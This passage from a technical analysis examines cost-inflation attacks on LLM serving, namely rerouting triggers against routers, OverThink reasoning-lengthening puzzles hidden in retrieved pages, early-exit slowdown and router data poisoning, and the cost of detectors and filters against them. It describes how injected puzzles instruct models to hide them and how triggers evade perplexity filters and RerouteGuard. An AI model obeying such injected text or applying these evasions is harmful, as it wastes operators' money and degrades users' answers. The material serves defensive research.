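If Astra also loses 2 points, the whole system's accuracy falls by 2 points and Astra's advantage shrinks to 10 points. The operator must then move 20% of traffic. The table adds the cost of the rewrite on Luna and uses the same assumptions as before, that the rewrite disables every trigger and that the upgrade rate without it is 87%.

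| Effect of paraphrasing and response | Added cost per million queries | Total with the rewrite | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of quality | $0 | $370 | 5.5% |
| Sol loses 2 points; failures rerun on Astra | $208 | $578 | 8.5% |
| Sol loses 2 points; lower threshold | $1,300 | $1,670 | 25% |
| Both lose 2 points; lower threshold | $3,120 | $3,490 | 51% |

The accuracy figures are illustrative, and the last two rows assume that the operator moves typical queries. A router that can identify the queries where Astra helps most would need to move fewer. An operator who accepts the lower quality avoids the added cost, but users get worse answers. None of these losses occur if only the router reads the paraphrase.

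Paraphrasing can also raise costs when the answers stay correct. In the queue test, GPT-5.4 at high effort averaged 2,052 reasoning tokens on the original wording and 3,455 on the other wording, 68% more. This is an extreme case, because Jiang and Zhai chose a task that requires far more reasoning than most chatbot questions. But if paraphrasing made ordinary 400-token answers 10% longer, the extra output would cost $1,000 per million queries split evenly between Astra and Sol, nearly three times as much as the paraphrasing itself.

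## Filtering and paraphrasing tested against attacks that lengthen reasoning

Nobody seems to have published a test of paraphrasing against rerouting triggers, but researchers have tested both paraphrasing and filtering against a different attack that inflates an operator's bill. That attack makes reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, produce far more of it than the question requires, without changing which model is chosen. Providers bill the reasoning as output tokens and often hide it from the user.

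*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) introduced this form of the attack. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and the September 2026 version covers nine models.

### How OverThink works

The attacker adds a time-consuming puzzle to something the application will read, such as a web page, a shared document or a file in a code repository. The added text presents the puzzle as a necessary part of the job and includes an instruction to keep it out of the answer. When an innocent user later asks a question and the application retrieves this text, the model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question, usually correctly. The user notices at most a delay. The operator, who often charges a flat fee or nothing, pays for the extra tokens.

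The attacker gets no better answers this way, so the motive is sabotage. But the attacker doesn't need an account with the application, and one edited page affects everyone whose question leads to it.

Averaged over three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find harder, took 8,923. Tasks with many small steps lengthen reasoning the most, because the model checks each step and often backtracks.

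Kumar and colleagues distinguish context-agnostic attacks, which put the same text into any page, from context-aware attacks, which use a puzzle written for one page and tied to facts that a reader needs. A defence that deletes a context-aware puzzle may therefore delete those facts too. The attacker can prepare either kind of attack on a different model from the target. Puzzles optimised on OpenAI's o1 made DeepSeek-R1 use 12 times as many reasoning tokens as usual.

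Retrieved text is only one way to lengthen reasoning. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training and small prompt changes that keep the model from stopping.

### How many tokens it adds

The largest test used the context-agnostic attack on three datasets. SQuAD contains questions about short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA contains factual questions that the researchers paired with whole articles, and MuSR contains problems that require deductions from stories of several hundred words. The table gives average reasoning tokens without and with the attack for six of the nine models.

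| Model | SQuAD | FreshQA | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 570 → 7,150 | 1,300 → 7,710 |
| o3-mini | 140 → 4,900 | 560 → 2,180 | 650 → 4,920 |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 560 → 3,610 | 1,030 → 5,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 450 → 5,820 | 1,180 → 5,680 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 340 → 1,710 | 670 → 1,810 |
| Grok | 430 → 11,730 | 960 → 10,590 | 970 → 10,900 |

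The increase for o1 on SQuAD, a factor of 46, is the largest in the test. Much of it comes from how easy the questions are, since o1 normally answers them with hardly any reasoning. The attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on each of the three datasets, but on the murder mysteries this was only a sixfold increase.

The attack increases the operator's bill by a smaller factor than it increases the reasoning, because the operator also pays for input. At the o1 prices given in the paper ($15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens), the cost of an average SQuAD question rises from 1.4 cents to about 46 cents, a factor of 33. The cost of a FreshQA question, which includes a long article, rises from about 15 cents to 55 cents, a factor of 3.7.

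Newer models did not consistently use more tokens under attack. GPT-5 used more than the older o3-mini on FreshQA and the murder mysteries, but fewer on SQuAD. It used fewer than o1 on all three. Accuracy on SQuAD and FreshQA mostly stayed within a few percentage points of normal. It sometimes fell further on the stories; for example, Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

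Kumar and colleagues also tried the attack on ChatGPT by uploading a document about Mars landings. ChatGPT took 11 seconds to answer with the clean document and 93 seconds when the document contained a puzzle, but it still gave the right answer.

### The defence experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested the defences on MuSR rather than on the factual questions, because a model can often answer those from memory without the text. The puzzle was a long calculation about a sequence of decisions and rewards.

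None of the three guard products tested first, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, flagged the attack. The puzzles contain nothing harmful and none of the odd strings typical of jailbreaks, so a detector built to find those has nothing to flag. Llama Guard had also done no better than chance at detecting rerouting triggers.

They then tested filtering by instructing GPT-4o to keep only the parts of the retrieved text relevant to the user's question and return a shorter version. An oracle-LLM filter, by contrast, returns a verdict and leaves the text unchanged. In the last test, they instructed a language model to paraphrase the retrieved text while preserving its meaning and all important information.

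| Defence | Attack | Input tokens | Visible output tokens | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning relative to baseline | Accuracy | Answers on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (baseline) | 1,174 | 648 | 544 | 1.0 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Context-agnostic | 1,520 | 30 | 3,710 | 6.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Each guard product | Context-agnostic | 1,520 | 30 | 3,710 | 6.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Context-aware | 418 | 108 | 454 | 0.8 | 30% | 100% |
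| Filtering | Context-agnostic | 378 | 59 | 3,034 | 5.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-aware | 668 | 94 | 820 | 1.5 | 40% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-agnostic | 348 | 84 | 250 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

Filtering did worst against the cruder attack. Every answer was wrong and addressed the puzzle instead of the user's question, and most of the extra reasoning remained. The attack had added 346 tokens to the input, and 378 were left after filtering, about enough for the puzzle and the question, so GPT-4o apparently kept the puzzle and removed the story. It may have kept the puzzle because the added text presented it as essential, even though GPT-4o's instructions also said to remove misleading content.

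Against the context-aware attack, filtering shortened reasoning to slightly below the baseline, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. Kumar and colleagues report the 30% in their table but 40% in their text, where they also describe the loss as roughly half, which fits the table.

Paraphrasing completely removed the context-agnostic puzzle, but with the context-aware one the model still used 1.5 times as many reasoning tokens as at baseline. A faithful paraphrase should keep a puzzle that looks like part of the subject, just as it should keep a readable rerouting trigger. The paraphrases were also very short. The one for the context-agnostic attack cut the input from 1,520 tokens to 348, which makes it a summary, and summarizing a detective story can easily lose the clue needed to solve it.

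### How far to trust the accuracy figures

The 100% accuracy under attack with no defense is odd, because an irrelevant calculation should not help a model solve a mystery. In the larger MuSR tests, the attack usually left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

A small sample is the most likely explanation. Kumar and colleagues give no sample size for the defence experiment, but every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10%, which would be unlikely with many more than ten questions. If each row had ten questions, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 60% and 100% about 9% of the time, and one as large as that between 60% and 30% more than a third of the time. Only the fall to 0% is clearly larger than chance would explain.

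Guessing may also have been enough to answer some of the questions correctly about half the time. One murder mystery in the paper has only two suspects, and we can learn very little from accuracies of 40% to 60% on such questions.

The researchers also did not filter or paraphrase clean stories, so the loss of accuracy could come from the defence, the attack or both. Operators most need to know the loss on clean text, since nearly all retrieved pages are clean. The researchers report no undefended result for the context-aware attack on MuSR either, so readers can't tell from the table how much extra reasoning the defences removed. In a small test on FreshQA, that attack had increased o1's reasoning by a factor of 2.3.

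### When a check costs less than the reasoning it prevents

Let n be the number of tokens in the retrieved document, h the number of reasoning tokens a successful attack adds, and P_ans the answering model's price per output token. The attack share a is now the share of queries whose retrieved text contains a puzzle. Ignoring the short instruction and verdict, a model that reads the document and returns only a verdict saves money if

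n < a·t·h·P_ans / P_in,

where t is again the share of attacks caught and P_in is the checking model's input price.

GPT-6.2 Astra charges 400 times as much for an output token as GPT-6 Luna charges for an input token. Suppose an attack adds 3,000 reasoning tokens, about as many as it added to GPT-5's answers on FreshQA. If 1% of queries retrieve a puzzle and Luna catches them all, checking saves more than it costs for documents of up to about 12,000 tokens when Astra answers. When GPT-6.2 Sol answers, the limit is about 3,000 tokens, because Sol charges a quarter as much as Astra for output.

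The next table compares three kinds of output from Luna for a 10,000-token document, a 100-token instruction and a defence that stops every attack.

| What Luna returns | Cost per million queries | Break-even attack share, Astra answers | Break-even attack share, Sol answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-token verdict | $1,015 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| A paraphrase of the whole document | $6,010 | 5.0% | 20% |
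| A 1,000-token extract | $1,510 | pays without attacks | pays without attacks |

The extract pays for itself because the answering model reads 9,000 fewer tokens, which saves $72,000 per million queries on Astra and $18,000 on Sol, whether or not anybody attacks. But the operator needs to know that extracts keep the information the answer depends on, and the MuSR results give little reassurance that they do. Kumar and colleagues also mention splitting the document into chunks and retrieving only the most relevant ones, which many applications already do.

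These break-even points assume perfect detection. In the MuSR test, the GPT-4o filter removed only about a fifth of the extra reasoning from the context-agnostic attack, and the guard products removed none. If a verdict prevented only a fifth of the loss, it would break even on Astra at an attack share of about 4% instead of 0.8%.

### Why the defence has more to save here than in routing

A rerouting trigger costs nothing extra when the query would have gone to the strong model anyway, but a puzzle adds tokens whichever model answers. If a router splits queries with 10,000-token documents and 400-token answers evenly between Astra and Sol, a trigger with the usual 87% upgrade rate costs the operator an average of 3.1 cents, while a puzzle that adds 3,000 tokens costs 7.5 cents. Screening every query with Luna, assuming it makes no errors, breaks even when 3.2% of queries carry a trigger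 or 1.4% retrieve a puzzle.

The gap between the models also limits how much a trigger can cost, but a harder puzzle can cost more, up to the operator's output limit. If the attack had added 10,000 tokens, roughly as many as it did with Grok, each query that Astra answered would have cost an extra 40 cents.

The operator may also be able to check a document once and store the verdict. If 100 queries retrieve the same page, the checking cost per query falls to a hundredth, and the break-even share on Astra falls from 0.8% to less than 0.01%. Storing also works for paraphrases, but not for extracts, which depend on the question. The operator must repeat the check when the page changes, since an attacker can add the puzzle after the page has passed. A router can't save this way on users' own queries, because most of them arrive only once.

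The defence also saves time, at least on attacked queries. The puzzle added 82 seconds in ChatGPT, a delay worth about 35 cents at the price implied by Anthropic's fast mode. That is three times the cost of 3,000 extra tokens on Astra. Clean queries still have to wait for the check unless the operator has already stored a verdict.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the share of queries that are attacks, which may be far lower here than for rerouting. Ordinary customers may be tempted to use a trigger, but only a saboteur gains from putting a puzzle in a web page, and the saboteur must also get the right application to read that page. However, the saboteur doesn't have to send any queries, and a puzzle on one popular page could reach thousands of users.

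### Defences inside the provider's system

Some defences avoid the second model call by working where the answering model runs. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that monitors the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. RADAR measures how much attention goes to the prompt and how much to the model's own reasoning. It uses this to classify the model as answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or repeating itself, and it was right about 90% of the time. When the model is reflecting too much or repeating itself, RADAR shifts the attention back towards a normal pattern.

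RADAR checks the state only when the length of the text reaches a power of two, so it checks three times as a response grows from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Across five models, the intervention cut the share of responses that fell into endless loops by 9.8 percentage points and mostly preserved performance on ordinary questions.

RADAR may do less against OverThink, though. A model working through a long calculation is making progress, so its reasoning could look useful even though the user never asked for the calculation. RADAR also needs access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model through an API doesn't have.

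*PD³F* (2025) describes a defence that runs on the provider's server. It groups requests by the resources they use, changes the order in which the server handles them and pushes excessively long responses to end. In tests on six open models, the defence produced no false positives, and performance remained stable when there was no attack.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) proposes keeping a database of prompts that have caused long reasoning and storing the model's processed version of each, with minimal overhead. This works best when attackers reuse prompts. But storing a processed prompt saves only the computation needed to read it again, and most of the computation in these attacks goes into the reasoning that follows. To save that as well, the provider would have to use the database to refuse or shorten matching requests.

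*Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests limiting the tokens each user can use. If the attack comes from puzzles placed in web pages, this limit would restrict the innocent users who asked the questions.

### An earlier case: networks that stop early

Researchers found the same conflict between savings and robustness several years earlier in early-exit networks, which resemble a cascade inside a single model. An early-exit network has small classifiers at several points along its layers and stops processing an input as soon as one of them is confident, so easy inputs use less computing.

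Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked such networks by altering images too slightly for people to notice. The changes left every early classifier with low confidence, so the image went through all the layers. The researchers measured savings as "efficacy", roughly the average share of the full computation that the network avoids. For one network trained on small photographs, the attack cut efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01.

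They then tried adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples. After training, this adds no computation per query, unlike a defense that checks every query. The table shows how it affected the savings and the accuracy on clean images.

| Training | Efficacy, clean images | Efficacy under attack | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% |
| On standard attacks (three versions) | 0.53–0.61 | 0.32–0.33 | 72% |
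| On the slowdown attack itself | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% |

The defence test also gives a break-even point. If a is the share of inputs that are attacks, the average saving is the clean efficacy times 1 − a plus the efficacy under attack times a. Networks trained on standard attacks save more computing than the undefended one only if attacks make up more than 33% to 44% of inputs. Training on the slowdown attack itself lowers that threshold to about 6.5%. Hong and colleagues note that this last network was no longer robust against attacks that aim to cause mistakes. That may matter little to someone who only wants to protect the savings, but the network also lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, which would matter to nearly everyone.

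*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) reports a worse result for small language models with early exits, using an attack that replaced a few words in each text. After adversarial training with the usual settings, efficacy was about 0.04 even on clean text, compared with 0.24 to 0.37 without the training. The models had become hard to slow down because they hardly ever stopped early. With a setting that made stopping easier, one model reached an efficacy of 0.65, but its accuracy was only 53%.

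Rewriting worked much better. Coalson and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 attacked texts from each of two datasets and asked it to fix them. On one dataset, the 12-layer model's average stopping layer fell from 11.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On the other, it fell from 9.6 to 7.1, and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Grammarly, a cheaper grammar checker, made almost no difference. But a call to ChatGPT uses far more computing than running all 12 layers of the small model, so rewriting every text would use much more computing than the early exits save.

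## Cheap detectors in place of a second language model

Screening and paraphrasing are expensive because a general-purpose language model has to process every query. A far smaller model may be enough to detect whether a query contains a trigger, and an operator can run one for a few dollars per million queries. At that price, legitimate queries flagged by mistake become a bigger problem than the cost of running the model.

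### Perplexity filters

The simplest detector measures perplexity. A language model reads the query and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a query with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 55 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 55 equally likely options. Triggers found by automatic search usually have high perplexity. The operator measures the perplexity of a sample of ordinary queries, sets a threshold above most of those values, and flags any query that exceeds it.

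Shafran and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In their example, they used a perplexity filter to separate plain GSM8K mathematics questions from the same questions with a trigger made for the similarity-weighted router. At a threshold of 55, the filter flagged 97% of the triggered questions and 3% of the plain ones.

They then changed the search to favour triggers that had both a high router score and about the same perplexity as an ordinary question. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the new queries. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the filter's ROC AUC (0.5 is chance) averaged 0.66 to 0.71 on GSM8K, depending on the router, and 0.50 to 0.55 on MT-Bench and MMLU. The target perplexity came from 100 GSM8K questions, yet the triggers were even harder to detect on the other two benchmarks, so an attacker doesn't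 need to know much about the filter's normal traffic.

Evasion made the triggers somewhat weaker. The table shows upgrade rates, in per cent, for the original triggers and for those with ordinary perplexity.

| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 → 100 | 90 → 59 | 98 → 70 |
| Matrix factorisation | 100 → 98 | 78 → 74 | 100 → 98 |
| BERT classifier | 100 → 98 | 100 → 66 | 100 → 88 |
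| LLM grading difficulty | 73 → 51 | 95 → 89 | 94 → 81 |

The average falls from 94% to 81%, so a filter that every attacker evades would still reduce the operator's loss by about a seventh. In the earlier example with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, attackers cost the operator $68 per million queries at a 1% attack share. The filter would save about $9 of that, but it would also flag nearly 30,000 honest queries.

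Long queries can hide even a crude trigger, because perplexity is an average over the whole text. Suppose a 10-token trigger has a perplexity of 10,000 on its own and the query has a perplexity of 30. Putting the trigger in front of a 50-token query raises the overall perplexity to 79, well above the threshold of 55, but putting it in front of a 600-token query raises the perplexity only to 33. The operator could score short passages separately, but each extra passage is another chance to flag an honest user.

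### Cutting out suspicious text

Some filters delete the suspicious part of a query instead of flagging the whole query. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) tested three of these on cascades. Its attack adds a suffix that degrades the cheap model's answer and causes the check to err. On the Headline dataset, the version aimed only at raising cost increased a two-model cascade's average cost by 67% and reduced its accuracy from 78% to 63%.

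One filter used perplexity, another checked for abnormal character patterns, and the third counted characters per token, since tokenizers tend to break gibberish into shorter pieces than ordinary words. The table shows results for the mildest and strictest settings against the cost attack.

| Filter | Setting | Attacks stopped | Harmless queries damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Mild | 17% | 6.6% |
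| Perplexity | Strict | 62% | 24.8% |
| Character patterns | Mild | 16% | 2.0% |
| Character patterns | Strict | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| Characters per token | Mild | 31.5% | 14.7% |
| Characters per token | Strict | 78.5% | 45.5% |

If 1% of a million queries were attacks, the strict perplexity filter would stop 6,200 of them and damage about 246,000 legitimate queries. Even the mild pattern filter, which has the best ratio in the table, would damage 12 legitimate queries for every attack it stopped. Sun and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the suffix, which slightly raised the cost of the attack.

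### How RerouteGuard works

RerouteGuard, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is a detector trained specifically on rerouting triggers. It compares each query with known harmless ones to determine whether they belong to the same category, rather than classifying the query in isolation.

For the harmless examples, the researchers took 38,547 real questions, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and scored them with the four RouteLLM routers. They kept the 11,557 that every router placed in the easier half, since these are the queries a trigger can upgrade. They made 50 triggers with each of three attack methods and put a random trigger in front of each question. They used 60% of the triggers for training and the rest for validation and testing.

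One method is the search by Shafran and colleagues, which uses the router's scores. The other two come from *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025). One uses the router's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the score, and the other produces the readable GPT-4o passages.

The detector uses XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual encoder that turns a text into a list of numbers. It was trained on pairs of queries to produce similar numbers when both queries were harmless or both contained triggers, and different numbers when only one contained a trigger. In about half of the mixed pairs, the two queries were the same question with and without a trigger, so the model could not succeed by comparing topics.

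RerouteGuard pairs each new query with four harmless ones from the training data and blocks the query if at least three pairs are mismatches. This takes 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 8.00 seconds for the four routers, so the check could run alongside any of them without adding delay. On an accelerator that rents for $3 an hour and is always busy, it would cost about $7.50 per million queries, a tenth of the price of screening with GPT-6 Luna. With Astra and Sol, it would break even if 0.11% of queries were attacks and it made no mistakes.

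### Comparison with other cheap defences

RerouteGuard detected nearly every trigger in the tests. Half of the queries in each test set had triggers, and its accuracy was 1.00 in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and question set and 0.99 in the other. The table shows the percentage of attacks on the BERT router that succeeded under each defence, using ordinary chat questions.

| Defence | Search using scores | Search using gradients | Readable passages |
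|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Perplexity filter | 34 | 6 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 48 | 55 | 47 |
| Vote among four routers | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| RerouteGuard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perplexity filter missed every readable passage. To avoid flagging ordinary users, the researchers had set its threshold at the highest perplexity among a selection of harmless queries. But its accuracy against readable passages was only 0.43, so it must also have flagged about 14% of the harmless chat questions. On MMLU, where the questions are more uniform, it flagged nothing, with or without a trigger.

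Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, flagged nearly all harmless queries as well as those with triggers. On MMLU and GSM8K, it scored the same as a program that flags everything. Llama Guard flagged about half of the queries, whether or not they had a trigger.

Voting failed because a trigger that works on one router often works on others. Voting even helped the attacker against the more resistant routers. Attacks on the LLM that grades difficulty succeeded 86% to 100% of the time with no defence and 99% to 100% with voting. The operator would also have to run all four routers on every query, including the one that takes eight seconds.

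Zhang and colleagues tested whether the comparison with harmless queries mattered by training a version that classified each query alone. It matched RerouteGuard on chat questions like those in its training data, but it flagged more than 85% of the harmless questions from MMLU and GSM8K. It had apparently learned to recognize chat questions and treat anything else as an attack. *False Floors* (2026) reports a similar problem in safety routing, where evaluations become unreliable once the queries differ from those in the test. RerouteGuard passed this check on exam questions and school mathematics, but an operator's traffic may also include text the researchers did not test, such as pasted logs, poems and code.

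### Attacks the tests left out

An attacker who knows about RerouteGuard can search for triggers that fool both it and the router. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, RerouteGuard stopped every such attack when the search used only the detector's output. When the search also used the detector's gradients, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector.

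The first result comes from a rather weak attack. The search ran the detector on the trigger alone, although the detector would later see the trigger and the query together, and the researchers report only one setting for the balance between the two goals. The second result is an average, so every trigger may have worked about 30% of the time, or a few may have worked almost always. An attacker would much prefer a few reliable triggers, since one is enough, as the 2025 results on OpenRouter showed.

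Keeping the detector's parameters secret should help. But the paper describes the training method in detail, so an attacker could train a copy and use it to prepare triggers. Nobody seems to have tested how well such triggers would work against the original detector.

The test triggers were new to RerouteGuard, but they came from the same three attack methods as the training triggers, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to those methods. A fairer test would train it on two of the methods and test it on the third, or use the attack by Tang and colleagues, which puts its triggers at the end of the query.

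The trigger's position matters because RerouteGuard reads at most 256 tokens. If it cuts off longer queries, as encoders of this kind usually do, it can't detect a trigger at the end of a 600-token query. The operator could check such a query in three parts with little extra computation. But if each part of a harmless query had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the whole query would have a 7.3% chance.

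### How many flagged queries are attacks

Zhang and colleagues put RerouteGuard's average false-positive rate below 2.5% in the introduction and below 4% in the conclusion, but these are upper limits, not measurements. The rate on easy chat questions must be at most 1%, because half of the queries in that test were harmless and the accuracy rounds to 1.00.

RerouteGuard makes more mistakes on hard queries. The researchers tested it on 11,421 ordinary questions, without triggers, that all four routers placed in the harder half, and it wrongly flagged about 4% of them. This is not surprising, because triggers make a query look hard to the router, and the detector's training questions were all easy. These are also the queries for which users most need the strong model.

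As the example with GPT-4.1 mini showed, false alarms can outnumber attacks when attacks are rare. The share of flagged queries that really are attacks is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f),

where a and t have the same meaning as before and f is now the false-positive rate. Suppose 1% of a million queries are attacks and the detector catches all 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 2.5%, it also flags 24,750 of the 990,000 honest queries, so only 29% of the queries it blocks are attacks. In the balanced test sets, the same detector would be right about 98% of the queries it flagged.

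An operator can measure f by running the detector on past traffic without acting on the results. This takes a larger sample than most researchers have used. If a detector flags none of 100 harmless queries, the number used in the MMLU and GSM8K tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% interval). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,700 harmless queries with no false alarms. Past traffic may contain a few attacks, so someone has to check the flagged queries.

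### What false alarms cost

Let k be the cost of a false alarm. A detector then saves money only if

d + (1 − a)·f·k < a·t·u·(1 − p)(c_s − c_w),

which is the earlier defence test with the false alarms added. With Astra and Sol, the usual 87% upgrade rate and an even split of ordinary traffic, each caught attack saves 0.68 cents, assuming the operator rejects flagged queries and attackers resend theirs without the trigger. The table ignores the small cost of running the detector and assumes that it catches every attack and that 1% of queries are attacks.

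| False-positive rate | Honest queries flagged per million | Share of flagged queries that are attacks | Highest affordable cost per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 91% | 6.9 cents |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% | 0.69 cents |
| 2.5% | 24,750 | 29% | 0.27 cents |
| 4% | 39,600 | 20% | 0.17 cents |

Anthropic's fast mode implies a price of 0.43 cents per second of delay, so 0.27 cents covers about 0.6 seconds of a user's time. Nobody can read an error message and reword a question that quickly. If it takes ten seconds, a false alarm costs 4.3 cents, and a detector with a 2.5% false-positive rate breaks even only when about 14% of queries are attacks. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, it breaks even when 0.6% of queries are attacks. The user also may not know what to change, because nothing was wrong with the question.

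Sending flagged queries to the weak model is gentler, since the user still gets an answer. It also saves more per attack, about 1.46 cents. But some honest users get the weak model's answer instead of Astra's. If half of the honest queries are hard, and the detector flags 4% of those and none of the rest, this affects 19,800 honest queries per million.

Each of these downgrades saves 1.56 cents, but this isn't a real gain, because the operator chose a threshold that sent the query to Astra, presumably judging the better answer to be worth at least the extra 1.56 cents. Stopping the attacks saves $146 per million queries, or 0.74 cents for each honest query downgraded. The two savings add up to 2.3 cents per downgrade, so the detector does more harm than good if the better answers are worth more than that on average, which is about one and a half times their extra cost.

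False alarms may also fall mainly on one group of users. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that an acceptable average can hide very poor results for some users, such as speakers of a minority language, and suggest setting a minimum quality for each group. The same applies to detectors. If a detector wrongly flags half the queries from the 5% of users who write in a particular language, and flags nobody else, its average false-positive rate is 2.5%. An operator who looks only at the average won't notice that these users can hardly use the application.

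### Models that only choose an answer

Screening might cost less with a typed decision model, a newer kind of small model, than with an ordinary language model. A typed decision model reads a text and a question with fixed answer options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers already use such models as routers and as guards against malicious input.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven of them on 150 prompt injections (texts that try to override an application's instructions) and 150 harmless queries. He compared them with ordinary language models, some limited to a one-token answer and some allowed to reason first. The table gives a selection, and its last column uses a threshold tuned to flag 1% of harmless queries.

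| Model | Median delay | Attacks caught, default threshold | Attacks caught, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B (decision model) | 0.04 s | 11% | 23% |
| d1-3B (decision model) | 0.02 s | 57% | 81% |
| Clef-Flash-9B (decision model) | 0.06 s | 82% | 99% |
| Gemma4-8B, one token | 0.08 s | 67% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 28.6 s | 55% | 55% |

With a tuned threshold, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that answered in one token did almost as well as the best decision models. The smallest decision model was too weak to be useful. These results concern injections, and nobody seems to have tested decision models on rerouting triggers, which usually contain no instructions to detect. At the default threshold, no model with at least 3 billion parameters flagged any of the 150 harmless queries, but with so few queries, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4%.

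The reasoning model was accurate when it finished, but it ran out of tokens on 39% of the attacks and only 3% of the harmless queries. The test counted an unfinished answer as "harmless", so the attacks that took longest to analyse got through. An operator who screens with a reasoning model should decide in advance how to treat queries it doesn't finish analysing.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports that Jev, the best-known hosted decision model, takes about 0.3 seconds and costs about 4 cents per million input tokens. At that price, screening a million 600-token queries, each with 100 tokens of instructions, costs $28, compared with $75 for Luna. Actual bills may be higher, since *TypedBench* (2026) reports a total of about $1 for 46,000 calls with 9.4 million input tokens, or nearly 11 cents per million. At that rate, the screen would cost about as much as Luna.

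Jev is not robust to attackers who adapt to it. Liu and colleagues found that common prompt injections never changed a correct answer, but texts found by an automatic search often did. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early studies, cites a test using additions that did not affect which answer was right. In that test, optimised additions changed 61% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 2% for neutral ones.

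Routing and screening in one call carries a risk with decision models too. Delaunay found that putting two questions in the same request changed 15% of one model's multiple-choice answers, though the answers of four of the seven models hardly changed.

### Routers that resist triggers

A router that ignored triggers would need no detector and would cost nothing extra per query. *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities* compares several kinds of router and concludes that those without trained parameters, such as similarity-weighted ranking, are the most robust, while those based on deep neural networks are the least. The later tests by Zhang and colleagues do not support this ranking. Both groups used the same method to make readable triggers, with these success rates:

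| Router | Lin and colleagues, chat questions | Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 30% | 79% |
| Matrix factorisation | 37% | 63% |
| LLM grading difficulty | 69% | 41% |

The order is exactly reversed. The groups used different questions, thresholds and measures of success. Lin and colleagues counted all simple questions that scored above the threshold with the trigger, while Zhang and colleagues counted only those that the trigger had moved above it.

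The threshold probably matters a lot for similarity-weighted ranking, whose scores hardly vary. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, triggers from the score-based search raised its scores by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, yet 90% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model crossed the threshold, which lay in the middle of the tightly clustered scores. A higher threshold might make this router much harder to attack. It might not protect other routers, since some triggers moved every query on OpenRouter to the strong model, even though OpenRouter rarely chose that model without them.

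Similarity-weighted ranking did better against poisoned training data. Routers often learn from public ratings on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where attackers can submit ratings. Lin and colleagues added a nonsense phrase to a tenth of the simple training questions and labelled these as needing the strong model. Adding the phrase to test questions then sent 98% of them to the strong model with the LLM grader and 86% with matrix factorisation, but at most 1.3% with similarity-weighted ranking. The poisoned matrix-factorisation router lost only 0.2% of its accuracy on clean questions, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

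The obvious way to harden a router is to add triggers to simple training questions and keep the label "simple". No published study seems to have done this. Adversarial training made early-exit networks harder to slow down but less accurate, and a hardened router might similarly become worse at telling easy questions from hard ones.

Any loss of routing accuracy must be very small, because sending Astra half a percentage point more traffic to compensate for it would cost more than the attacks do when they make up 1% of traffic. Some routers also have little routing accuracy to lose. In a test reported by Elbakoury and colleagues, a trained router answered 96.28% of 2,500 new mathematics questions correctly, while choosing models at random at the same cost gave 96.32%.

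A hardened router would also need retraining as new attacks appear, and each round gives attackers another chance to poison the training data. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that this risk is greatest when a router learns from its own production traffic, because attackers can then submit queries and watch how the routing changes.

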